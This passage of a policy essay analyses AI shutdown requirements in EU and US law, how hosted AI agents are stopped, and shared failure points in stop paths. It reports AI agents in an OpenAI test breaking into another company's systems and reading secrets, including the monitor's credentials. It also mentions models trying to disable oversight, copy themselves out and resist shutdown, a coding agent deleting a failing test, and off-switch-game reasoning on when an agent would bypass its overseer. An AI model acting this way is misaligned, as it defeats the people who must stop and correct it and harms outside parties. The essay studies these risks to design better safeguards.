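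The power to suspend access would have mattered more at Knight Capital than the power to cancel orders. Cancelling orders can't reverse completed trades, and Knight Capital's router completed four million of them. The router would also have kept sending new orders after each cancellation. An exchange could have blocked these orders by cutting the firm's connection while the firm's engineers were still looking for the fault, but every other exchange receiving them would have had to do the same.

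## Laws and bills requiring an off switch for AI, 2024 to 2026

The EU's trading rules require one stop function at the trading firm and another at the exchange. None of the main AI laws or bills in the EU and the United States requires stop functions at two separate organisations, although a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 came close. The table compares four of them.

| | Status in December 2026 | Ways to stop the system | Must they be independent? | Who checks that they work? |
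|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Law, but the stop requirement applies from December 2027 | One | No | Usually the supplier |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | One for the developer, one for the company renting out the computers | No | An outside auditor, for the developer's only |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Law | None | – | – |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Before a House committee | One | No | Nobody, until after an emergency order |

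### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide which emergency patients to treat first. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the article on human oversight, explains that suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. The article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the person in charge be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

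A single button satisfies this wording. The phrase "safe state" is harder to satisfy, because it depends on what happens after the system stops. A machine tool is usually safe once it stops moving, but a hospital triage system is safe to stop only if nurses can take over. Article 14 does not require the hospital to keep them practiced at triage.

Article 14 does require a second check in one situation, where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article does not require a second way to stop a system.

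Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Suppliers can achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but they can also choose another method, and those who choose redundancy can decide what to duplicate. A spare server that keeps the triage system running would count, so a supplier could comply with Article 15 and still leave the stop button as a single point of failure.

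More than one organisation could often stop a high-risk system. A hospital that has reason to think its system is dangerous must suspend its use and tell the supplier. A supplier that finds its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. But the act does not require the two to use separate equipment. If the hospital's button only sends a request to the supplier's servers, a fault in those servers could prevent both organisations from stopping the system.

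For most uses on the act's high-risk list, the supplier also assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to test the stop button before the system goes on sale. AI built into products such as machinery or medical devices can need an outside assessor.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

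One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that suppliers were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A supplier that follows such a standard can presume that it complies with the act. Until the other standards appear, suppliers have no agreed European test of whether a stop button is good enough.

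Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their suppliers significantly change the design. This makes the act more like England's staircase rule than the 1862 mining act. The exemption may matter less for software than for buildings, because suppliers redesign software far more often than owners rebuild tower blocks.

Article 14 also does not cover a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, unless someone builds it into a high-risk system. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model from the market. The provider would carry out that order with whatever controls it already had.

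### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It mainly applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that few if any models had reached at the time. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled.

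The bill would also have regulated companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have needed its own way to shut down whatever the customer was training or running. If a developer could not or would not stop its model, the owner of the computers could have stopped it instead, much as an exchange can cut off a malfunctioning trading firm.

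Of the four texts, this came closest to a two-shaft rule, but a developer with its own data centres would have held both switches. Even where two companies were involved, the bill did not require them to use separate staff, accounts or networks.

SB 1047 had stronger compliance checks. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were meeting the bill's requirements, including the shutdown duty. They would also have had to write down in advance the conditions under which they would order a full shutdown, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An engineer dealing with a dangerous model would at least have had a document to consult, which staff at Knight Capital did not have.

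Wiener amended the shutdown duty after developers of open-weight models objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. In the final bill, the duty covered only models under the developer's control. Developers could comply with this version, but they could also escape the duty for a model by giving up control of it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and so might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the threshold but a weaker one of the shutdown duty, because a developer needs to be able to stop a large model whatever its customers use it for.

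A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. It took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

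SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the matching duty on computing companies and the annual outside audit. California may therefore learn that a company has lost control of a model without having required the company to be able to stop it. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so it can enforce a promise to maintain and test two ways to shut down models, but only if the developer chose to put that promise in its framework.

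### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems during an internal test. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The text that Lieu's office published would put the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, in charge of the rules.

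The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it ran such a system, or a product that incorporated one, and offered it to others through a hosted or similar service, and if it and its affiliates had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

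Read literally, the revenue test would miss new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer might not need an off switch for it until January 2028, when a newer model could already have replaced it. The department could avoid this by counting a company's models together. The bill requires the department to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

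The department would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring each company to maintain "a technical capability" to do four things:

- stop the system's inference, meaning the running of the trained model to produce outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference. The four actions are also not separate stop paths, because one control panel could perform all of them. If the only administrator account stopped working, the company could lose all four at once.

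The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to how serious and immediate the risk was. A company might slow the system down, reduce its computing power or disable one of its abilities. These measures would be useful in the many cases where a full shutdown would do more harm than the fault.

The last measure on the list is moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This is the bill's only provision for an exit path, and the department could consider it and leave it out. The bill also allows the exit to be an earlier version, which may share the newer version's faults and run in the same data centres. Britain's 1887 mining act did require a second exit, though it too allowed one that could fail along with the main exit.

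### A switch that nobody has to test

The bill does not require companies to test their off switches or hold drills. The department would have to verify a shutdown only after it had issued an emergency order and the company had confirmed that it had complied. It could choose to investigate or demand documents sooner. It would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, with a deadline 90 days later than the one for the compulsory rule.

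An off switch that works now may fail later because companies keep changing their software, and a routine update can go as badly wrong as Knight Capital's did. After Salem, American nuclear regulators required separate tests of each way to open the breakers, but the bill doesn't require equivalent tests for AI off switches.

Another clause makes the lack of testing more serious. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a company that tests its switch every month and repairs any fault it finds. But a company that never tests may discover a fault only when someone needs the switch, and the 30 days would start then. The clause makes no exception for emergency orders, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might still avoid a penalty by repairing it within 30 days.

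The bill also lets a company keep selling access while its off switch is broken, whereas Britain's 1954 mining act required mines to stop normal work soon after an exit failed.

### Emergency orders

If the department determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

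- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

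Only the second has a minimum level of harm, so the department can act before anyone dies. This is sensible, since a system that has begun to evade its shutdown mechanism may become harder to stop. But the department also has great discretion. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and the bill does not specify how much evidence the department would need. The requirement that action be proportionate should prevent a shutdown over a deleted test, but a court would probably have to set the limit.

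The department might also hear about an incident too late, because companies would have 15 days to report one, even in an emergency. California's SB 53 already sets a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, and an emergency power would be of little use without a similar deadline.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Keeping the weights would let investigators study what went wrong and let the company restart the system if the order turned out to be a mistake.

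The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force while the department considered the request. The department would then have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the department had to respond, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. The bill gives these rights of appeal only to the company, so a hospital that lost its triage system would receive just a notice, if sending one was practicable.

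The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The lower figure exceeds the revenue of the smallest covered system, which earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. The higher figure exceeds the daily revenue of any system that earns less than $7.3 billion a year. If a system earned much more, defying an order might still be profitable. The department could then ask the Attorney General to seek "appropriate relief" in court, which might include an injunction like the one in the 1887 mining law.

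### A second decision-maker without a second switch

The emergency power would let the government order a stop when a company was reluctant to lose revenue or had not recognised the danger. But the company would carry out the order, presumably with the same switch it would have used anyway. The bill would therefore add a second decision-maker but not a second way to stop the system.

Some invented figures show when this is enough. Suppose a company fails to order a stop in one emergency out of ten, and its switch fails once in 100 attempts. The system then keeps running in about 10.9 per cent of emergencies. If the government independently orders a stop in half the emergencies the company misses, the figure falls to about 6 per cent. A second, independent switch without the government's help would reduce it only to about 10 per cent, so adding a decision-maker helps more when the switch is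 already reliable.

The result changes if the system interferes with its own shutdown, one of the emergencies the bill lists. If that interference made the switch fail half the time, the system would keep running in 52.5 per cent of these emergencies, even with both the company and the government ready to order a stop. A backup switch that the system could not reach, and that failed once in 100 attempts, would cut this to about 5.5 per cent. The bill would therefore help most with ordinary accidents and companies' reluctance to order a stop, and least with the rogue systems its sponsors emphasise.

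The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, but OpenAI had not released the model involved. The German broadcaster DW also noted that the switch would not stop a product still in testing.

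The exclusion for testing arguably does not cover an agent that has reached another company's computers. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in "a controlled environment", and such an agent has left that environment. It is harder to argue that the bill covers systems that are not on offer. SB 1047 had no such gap, because its shutdown duty covered unreleased models, including those still in training.

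### The case for the bill

Supporters begin by arguing that nothing currently requires developers of powerful models to maintain a working ability to intervene, as stated in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. The release quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, pointing out that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. This is a good reason to require a shutdown capability, especially one that the model cannot access.

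Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which also supports the bill, compared off switches to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. He predicted that companies able to stop their agents would win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, companies already have some commercial reason to build good switches, and the law would matter most for harm to people who are not their customers.

The press release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Few people would oppose an off switch in principle, so the figure is weaker evidence that voters want the Department of Homeland Security to control one.

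*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the bill, argues for government control. A developer that noticed a serious problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to stop it. A government might also need to stop several companies' systems at once, and the group argues that no infrastructure exists for this. It also suggests an international switch. The argument about speed is persuasive, but the bill would only partly solve the problem, because the department would still have to consult two other officials and send an order to each company.

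### Who decides, and who else is harmed

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that the proposals leave three things "dangerously unclear": who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill names a decision-maker but is much vaguer about what counts as a shutdown and how strong the evidence must be.

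On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users. The order therefore in effect shut both models down worldwide. Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

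Lieu's office cites the same episode in favour of the bill, calling the use of an export law awkward. A dedicated law with consultation, a report to Congress and a right of appeal would be an improvement. But the June order reached too many people because Anthropic could not tell which accounts belonged to foreigners, not because it lacked an off switch. The bill's requirement to be able to suspend particular accounts would not have solved that problem.

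Other critics worry about businesses whose software relies on the models and would stop working after an order, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but it does not require a company or its customers to have a backup ready. The department might therefore have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and cutting off people who have no alternative.

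The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, argues that a compulsory switch would lead to catastrophe. It opens by imagining a rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its human controllers. The article treats this as science fiction, but if lawmakers take the possibility at all seriously, the changed passwords are a reason to require a second switch that does not depend on those servers.

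Like Scott Sagan's extra guards, compulsory switches could add danger, because each one gives an attacker another way to shut down a service that millions of people use. A law could reduce this danger by requiring strong security for each switch, approval from two people for a full shutdown except in an emergency, and a tested way to restart, but the House bill requires none of these.

Under a competing proposal from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, companies that sell advanced models in the United States would need a kill switch, but they, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate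 over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

The House bill's thresholds would exclude most medical software, which largely answers that question. But a prescription tool built on a covered model would still stop when the model did. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action. His own approach protects companies from a mistaken government order but offers no remedy if a company refuses to stop a profitable system.

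### Prospects in Congress

Neither bill has become law. Before Kennedy's attempt, senators in both parties told the Associated Press they did not expect Congress to pass AI legislation soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quotes Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Britain likewise did not require a second shaft in coal mines until after the Hartley disaster.

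At the end of November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a better position to promote it, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House from January.

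Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could limit what states do in the meantime. As two other House members introduced it, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include an off switch, so California could perhaps revive the shutdown duty from SB 1047, but not the outside audit that would have checked compliance with it. In November one of the sponsors outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but had not yet published its text.

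## How a deployed AI system is stopped, and what its stop paths share

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model in several ways, but those ways could all depend on the same equipment. To judge how serious this is, it helps to know how people stop a hosted AI system, one that runs on a supplier's computers and that customers use over the internet.

A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent is a program in the company's cloud account. For each decision, it sends a request to a model that an AI developer runs in a data centre, which may belong to a third firm. Each of these businesses can stop part of the system.

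### Six levels of stopping

| Action | Who can do it | Likely time | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the task | The company's staff | Seconds | Other tasks, and anything the agent has started elsewhere |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | The company, or the bank that issued them | Seconds to an hour or more | The agent, with any access that staff overlooked |
| Suspend the account | The AI developer | Minutes | The model, for everyone else |
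| Stop inference | The AI developer | Minutes to hours | Programs the agent has already started, and copies of the model elsewhere |
| Isolate the network | The data centre's operator | Minutes | The model, cut off from the outside |
| Cut the power | The data centre's operator | Minutes to hours | Copies in other data centres |

The times are rough estimates for someone who has the right permissions and already knows what to stop.

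Ending a task does not undo what the agent has done. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's staff began stopping test runs in which AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent had created an administrator account on an internal service 49 minutes earlier. Staff deleted it more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

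Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent use other systems. Without its key to the company's bank account, the invoice agent could still write payment orders, but the bank would refuse them. The bank can revoke the key even if nobody can reach the agent. But many systems issue temporary passes that work until they expire, even if the key has been revoked, so an agent may keep its access for an hour or so afterward.

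The developer of a model can refuse every request from one account, or stop the model for all customers. But a company running agents on someone else's model can shut down only its own integration, as Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*.

A developer might also replace a faulty model with an earlier version. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer, apparently OpenAI, said it could do this worldwide within 12 hours and had tested the procedure in the past year. That is fast for a global service, but Knight Capital's faulty router lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A model is easier to stop when few people use it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused access to an internal research model after noticing unwanted behaviour, and it credited the model's limited, monitored rollout.

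Isolating the network keeps the model from doing anything outside the data centre and preserves evidence for investigators. Cutting the power stops the machines. These are the only two actions in the table that someone can carry out by hand, by unplugging cables or opening a circuit breaker. They are also the most likely to interrupt other customers' work, so an engineer who might end one task on a suspicion would want to be nearly certain before switching off a data centre.

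### What the levels share

The invoice company seems to have six ways to stop its agent, but most begin with an employee signing in to a control panel. Large organisations often put all their control panels behind one login system, partly so they can remove a departing employee's access at once. If that system fails, nobody can use any of the panels.

Engineers control machines in distant data centres through a management network. If that network shares cables and routers with customers' traffic, a fault that disrupts the traffic can also cut off the engineers who need to fix it.

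The same few people may also receive every alarm. If a tired engineer dismisses a real alarm as false, nobody will use any of the six levels, however well the company has separated the equipment.

Outsiders know little about how far AI developers' controls share these parts. Two large network failures show what can happen when they do.

### Meta, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected the data centres of Facebook (now Meta) from one another. The company's tool for catching such mistakes had a bug. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

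A safeguard made the failure worse. Other computers find Facebook's sites through its DNS servers, which work like an address book. Each location with these servers took itself off the internet if it lost contact with the data centres. This was sensible when one location had a bad connection, because users could reach another. But when the whole network between the data centres failed, every location withdrew at once. The DNS servers were still working, but nobody could reach them (Facebook, 2021).

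The engineers normally reached the data centres over the network that had failed, and many of their repair tools needed DNS. Facebook's "out-of-band" access, a separate route into the equipment, was also down, so the company had to send engineers to the data centres in person. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that they could not get in at first.

ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*, an outside analysis, lists a lack of out-of-band access as one cause of the slow repair. Facebook's own account is more worrying, because it describes a backup route that failed along with the first and so evidently was not independent.

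Facebook promised to improve its testing, drills and overall resilience, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*.

### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, had a longer outage on 8 July 2022, lasting 26 hours. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage affected mobile phones, home internet, electronic payments and emergency calls. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to one deleted filter.

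Rogers was on the sixth of seven stages in a network upgrade when staff removed a filter that limited how much routing data reached the core routers. The excess data crashed those routers within minutes. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high-risk, but its scoring method lowered the rating for this stage because earlier stages had gone well. The low rating allowed staff to skip laboratory tests and senior approval.

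Rogers' management network ran over the core network that had just crashed. The operations centre had no backup link from another carrier, and staff took two hours and seven minutes to get there. Most employees also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, so they struggled to contact each other. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company sent out SIM cards from competing networks.

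Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause. At first they could not read the failed routers' error logs, and they suspected the wrong change because Rogers had made several that morning.

As at Hartley, the accident closed the route that people needed to deal with it. The comparison with stopping an AI system is less exact, because both companies were trying to restart a network, and a network failure stops much of what runs on it. But Facebook's DNS servers kept running when nobody could reach them, and an AI agent cut off in the same way could continue any task that needed nothing from outside its data centre.

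Rogers has since built a separate management network. It has also added backup links from other carriers to its operations centre and other critical sites, and given everyone on its incident and crisis teams a backup connection from another company. Xona Partners recommends that all network operators separate management traffic from customer traffic physically, using different cables and equipment. It also recommends separating them logically, using different settings, so that a mistaken command in one network does not change the other.

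Rogers also decided to give its mobile and fixed-line services separate core networks, but it had not finished the project when the review appeared. Xona Partners notes that this plan assumes Rogers will not make the same damaging change to both networks at once. Xona Partners also recommends regular drills, and it took the missing backup links as a sign that Rogers had not thoroughly tested its disaster plan.

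### OpenAI's 30-minute check

On 10 August 2026, 31 members of Congress, led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI replied on 31 August according to Casar (2026), but on 2 September according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), based on a review of the reply, reports that OpenAI's engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities".

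Goryachev attributes a 30-minute limit for checking alerts to the same letter. OpenAI had already published that limit on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report. In the letter, OpenAI referred the members of Congress to its public accounts.

The procedure mainly covers OpenAI's internal research, where the incident happened, rather than the service it sells to customers. Monitoring software examines a model's written reasoning and actions, and its most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because staff do not have to prove that something is wrong before they pause the activity.

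The report's timeline suggests how much difference the rule could make. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff would have prevented this if they had paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours earlier.

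That assumes they would have known what to pause. The alert concerned unusual activity on an internal service, and OpenAI only later connected it to the test runs. The company is building tools to find and halt test runs by type of task or agent. These tools could matter as much as the time limit.

OpenAI's 30-minute goal also covers only the time from when its monitors detect a problem to when staff are notified, so an hour could pass before anyone decides to pause. As Goryachev notes, checking an alert and stopping an agent each take additional time, and OpenAI has not published a figure for the whole process.

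Every stop path also depends on the monitors. OpenAI estimates in its report that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the system with hindsight, so this is a favourable test. Casar wrote that OpenAI had not answered a question about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

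OpenAI is also working on a way to end test runs automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly. Its eventual goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Such a shutdown would no longer depend on one on-call team, but it would still depend on the alarm. It would also cause more unwanted stops, which OpenAI can tolerate in an experiment because it can rerun it.

### Two buttons behind one login

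Suppose the invoice company gives its staff two stop buttons. One ends the agent's tasks, and the other revokes its key to the company's bank account. Either button alone prevents new payments, but staff reach both through the same login.

Suppose also that the login fails in one emergency out of 100, and that each button fails once in 100 attempts after someone has signed in. With one button, the chance of failing to stop the agent is

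0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, or about 2 per cent.

With both buttons, it is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 per cent.

The second button halves the risk, but almost all the remaining risk comes from the login. Even ten buttons could not bring it below 1 per cent.

A better design would keep the first button and replace the second with a phone call to the bank:

| | First path | New second path |
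|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The IT engineer on call | The finance manager on duty |
| What gives access | The company login | A code on paper in a safe |
| How the message travels | The company network | A mobile phone on another carrier |
| What raises the alarm | The agent's activity log | The bank's own list of payments |
| What stops | The agent's tasks | The bank's acceptance of its orders |

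People lose codes and banks keep callers waiting, so suppose the new path fails three times in 100. If its failures are independent of the first path's, the chance that both fail is 0.0199 × 0.03, or about 0.0006. The company would fail to stop the agent about once in 1,700 emergencies instead of once in 99. The new path is less reliable than the old second button, but both paths are about 17 times less likely to fail together because the new one does not need the login.

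The company would still have to keep the two paths independent. If the finance manager is on holiday and the IT engineer is covering, one person again controls both paths. If the agent handles the company's phone contracts, it could accidentally cancel the emergency phone. The company should test each path separately, for example by disabling the login on purpose and checking that the manager can still block a small test payment.

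The code should also let its holder block payments and do nothing else. A thief who found it could then interrupt the company's business but could not take its money or restart the agent. Neither path would recover money that had already left the account, so the bank should hold unusually large payments for a few hours.

### Restarts, copies and new targets

Engineers build online services to survive failures. If a program crashes, supervising software usually restarts it, and if a data centre loses power, another can take over its work. Such software may treat a deliberate power cut like an accident, so an operator who switches off one building could move an AI system elsewhere instead of stopping it. To prevent this, the operator also has to turn off the automatic restart. Every stop path may therefore depend on the software that controls restarts.

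A larger gap is that anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run a copy, even after the developer shuts down its own. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped the runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Developers of open-weight models cannot quarantine weights they have released, which was their objection to SB 1047. Cloud companies could still stop copies on their own machines, but only the person running a model at home could stop that copy. A law requiring two stop paths would therefore work best for models that only a few companies hold.

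An extra switch also needs protection from attackers, which may make it slower to use. The secure doors that keep intruders out of Facebook's data centres evidently delayed its engineers too.

The attacker could even be the AI system the switch is supposed to stop. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read the secrets, which included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. A second stop path would offer little protection if its passwords were in the same store.

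### The off-switch game

Unlike a mine, which does not respond to its exits, an AI system that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid its off switch, since it usually cannot reach the goal once it is off. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that some models have already tried to resist shutdown.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this incentive in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

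Suppose the invoice agent receives an unusual bill. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the bill is genuine, in which case paying it is worth 10 to the company. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is a fraud, and paying it would cost the company 20. A manager knows which it is. The expected values are:

- Pay at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the manager: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

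Waiting is worth 6 more than paying at once, because the manager will allow the payment if the bill is genuine and switch the agent off if it is not. An agent whose goal matches the company's therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of an action, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as much as acting at once or switching off.

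The advantage depends on the agent's uncertainty and the manager's judgement. If the agent were certain that the bill was genuine, paying and waiting would both be worth 10, and even a small loss from waiting would lead it to bypass the manager. If it were 95 per cent certain, paying at once would be worth 8.5. Waiting for a manager who makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time would be worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45. The agent would then expect to do slightly better by ignoring the off switch.

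The main objection is that the argument assumes much of what makes an AI system safe. The agent's goal has to match the company's, and the agent needs a reasonable idea of how it might be mistaken. If training had given it the goal of clearing as many invoices as possible, the manager's knowledge would be no use to it, and the off switch would only be an obstacle.

Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that designers' mistakes can remove the incentive to defer, even in an agent with the right general aim. If the designers forgot to include fraud among the possibilities the agent considers, for example, it could become certain that every bill was genuine. It would then ignore the manager in exactly the cases where the manager needed to stop it.

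A useful aim for designers, based on the game, is to build systems that remain unsure of what people want and treat an attempt to stop them as information. But a second stop path is most valuable when that design has failed. An agent that resists shutdown can be a common cause of failure for every switch it can reach, even if the switches use different logins, networks and staff. The invoice company's phone call to the bank would still work, as long as the agent could not get the code, impersonate the manager or change the number the manager calls.

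## Ways out for people who depend on an AI system

The invoice company must still pay its suppliers after it stops its agent. If staff have no other way to pay, they may hesitate to stop an agent that is behaving suspiciously, so a good exit path also makes a stop path easier to use. The company needs the exit just as much when it did not choose to stop, for example because the model's developer has gone bankrupt or a government has banned the model.

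### Three ways to carry on

The company could use a model from a second supplier, go back to an earlier or simpler system, or have people do the work.

| Exit | Most useful when | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | The first supplier closes, withdraws its model or has a technical fault | Both suppliers use the same data centre, or both models make the same mistake |
| An earlier or simpler system | A new version is faulty | The old version has the same fault, or no longer works with current records |
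| Human work | No AI system is available or trustworthy | There are too few people, they are out of practice, or they cannot open the records |

A second supplier protects the company well if the first goes bankrupt, but less well against a clever fraud. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, so a false invoice that gets past one model may also get past the other.

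An earlier version of the same model, which the AI Kill Switch Act would accept as a backup, can share even more faults with the current one. A simpler program might be safer, such as one that could pay only bills that match an existing order and leave the rest for a person.

People can usually handle unfamiliar cases, but they are slow. If the agent processes 1,000 invoices a day and the company's four clerks can each check 80, the clerks will get through 320. The company should decide in advance which third of its invoices matter most.

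*First Take*, from the consultancy Gartner, recommends that businesses place their own software between their agents and any one developer's model, so that they can switch quickly to another developer or to an open-weight model on their own servers. That open-weight model would keep working even if every AI developer cut them off.

However, automatic switching can undo a deliberate stop. If an attacker has taken over the invoice agent's instructions and the developer cuts the agent off, the switching software may treat this as an ordinary outage and connect the agent to another model, allowing the attack to continue. After a deliberate stop, the company should switch to people or a simple program until someone has found out what went wrong.

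### Exit duties in European law

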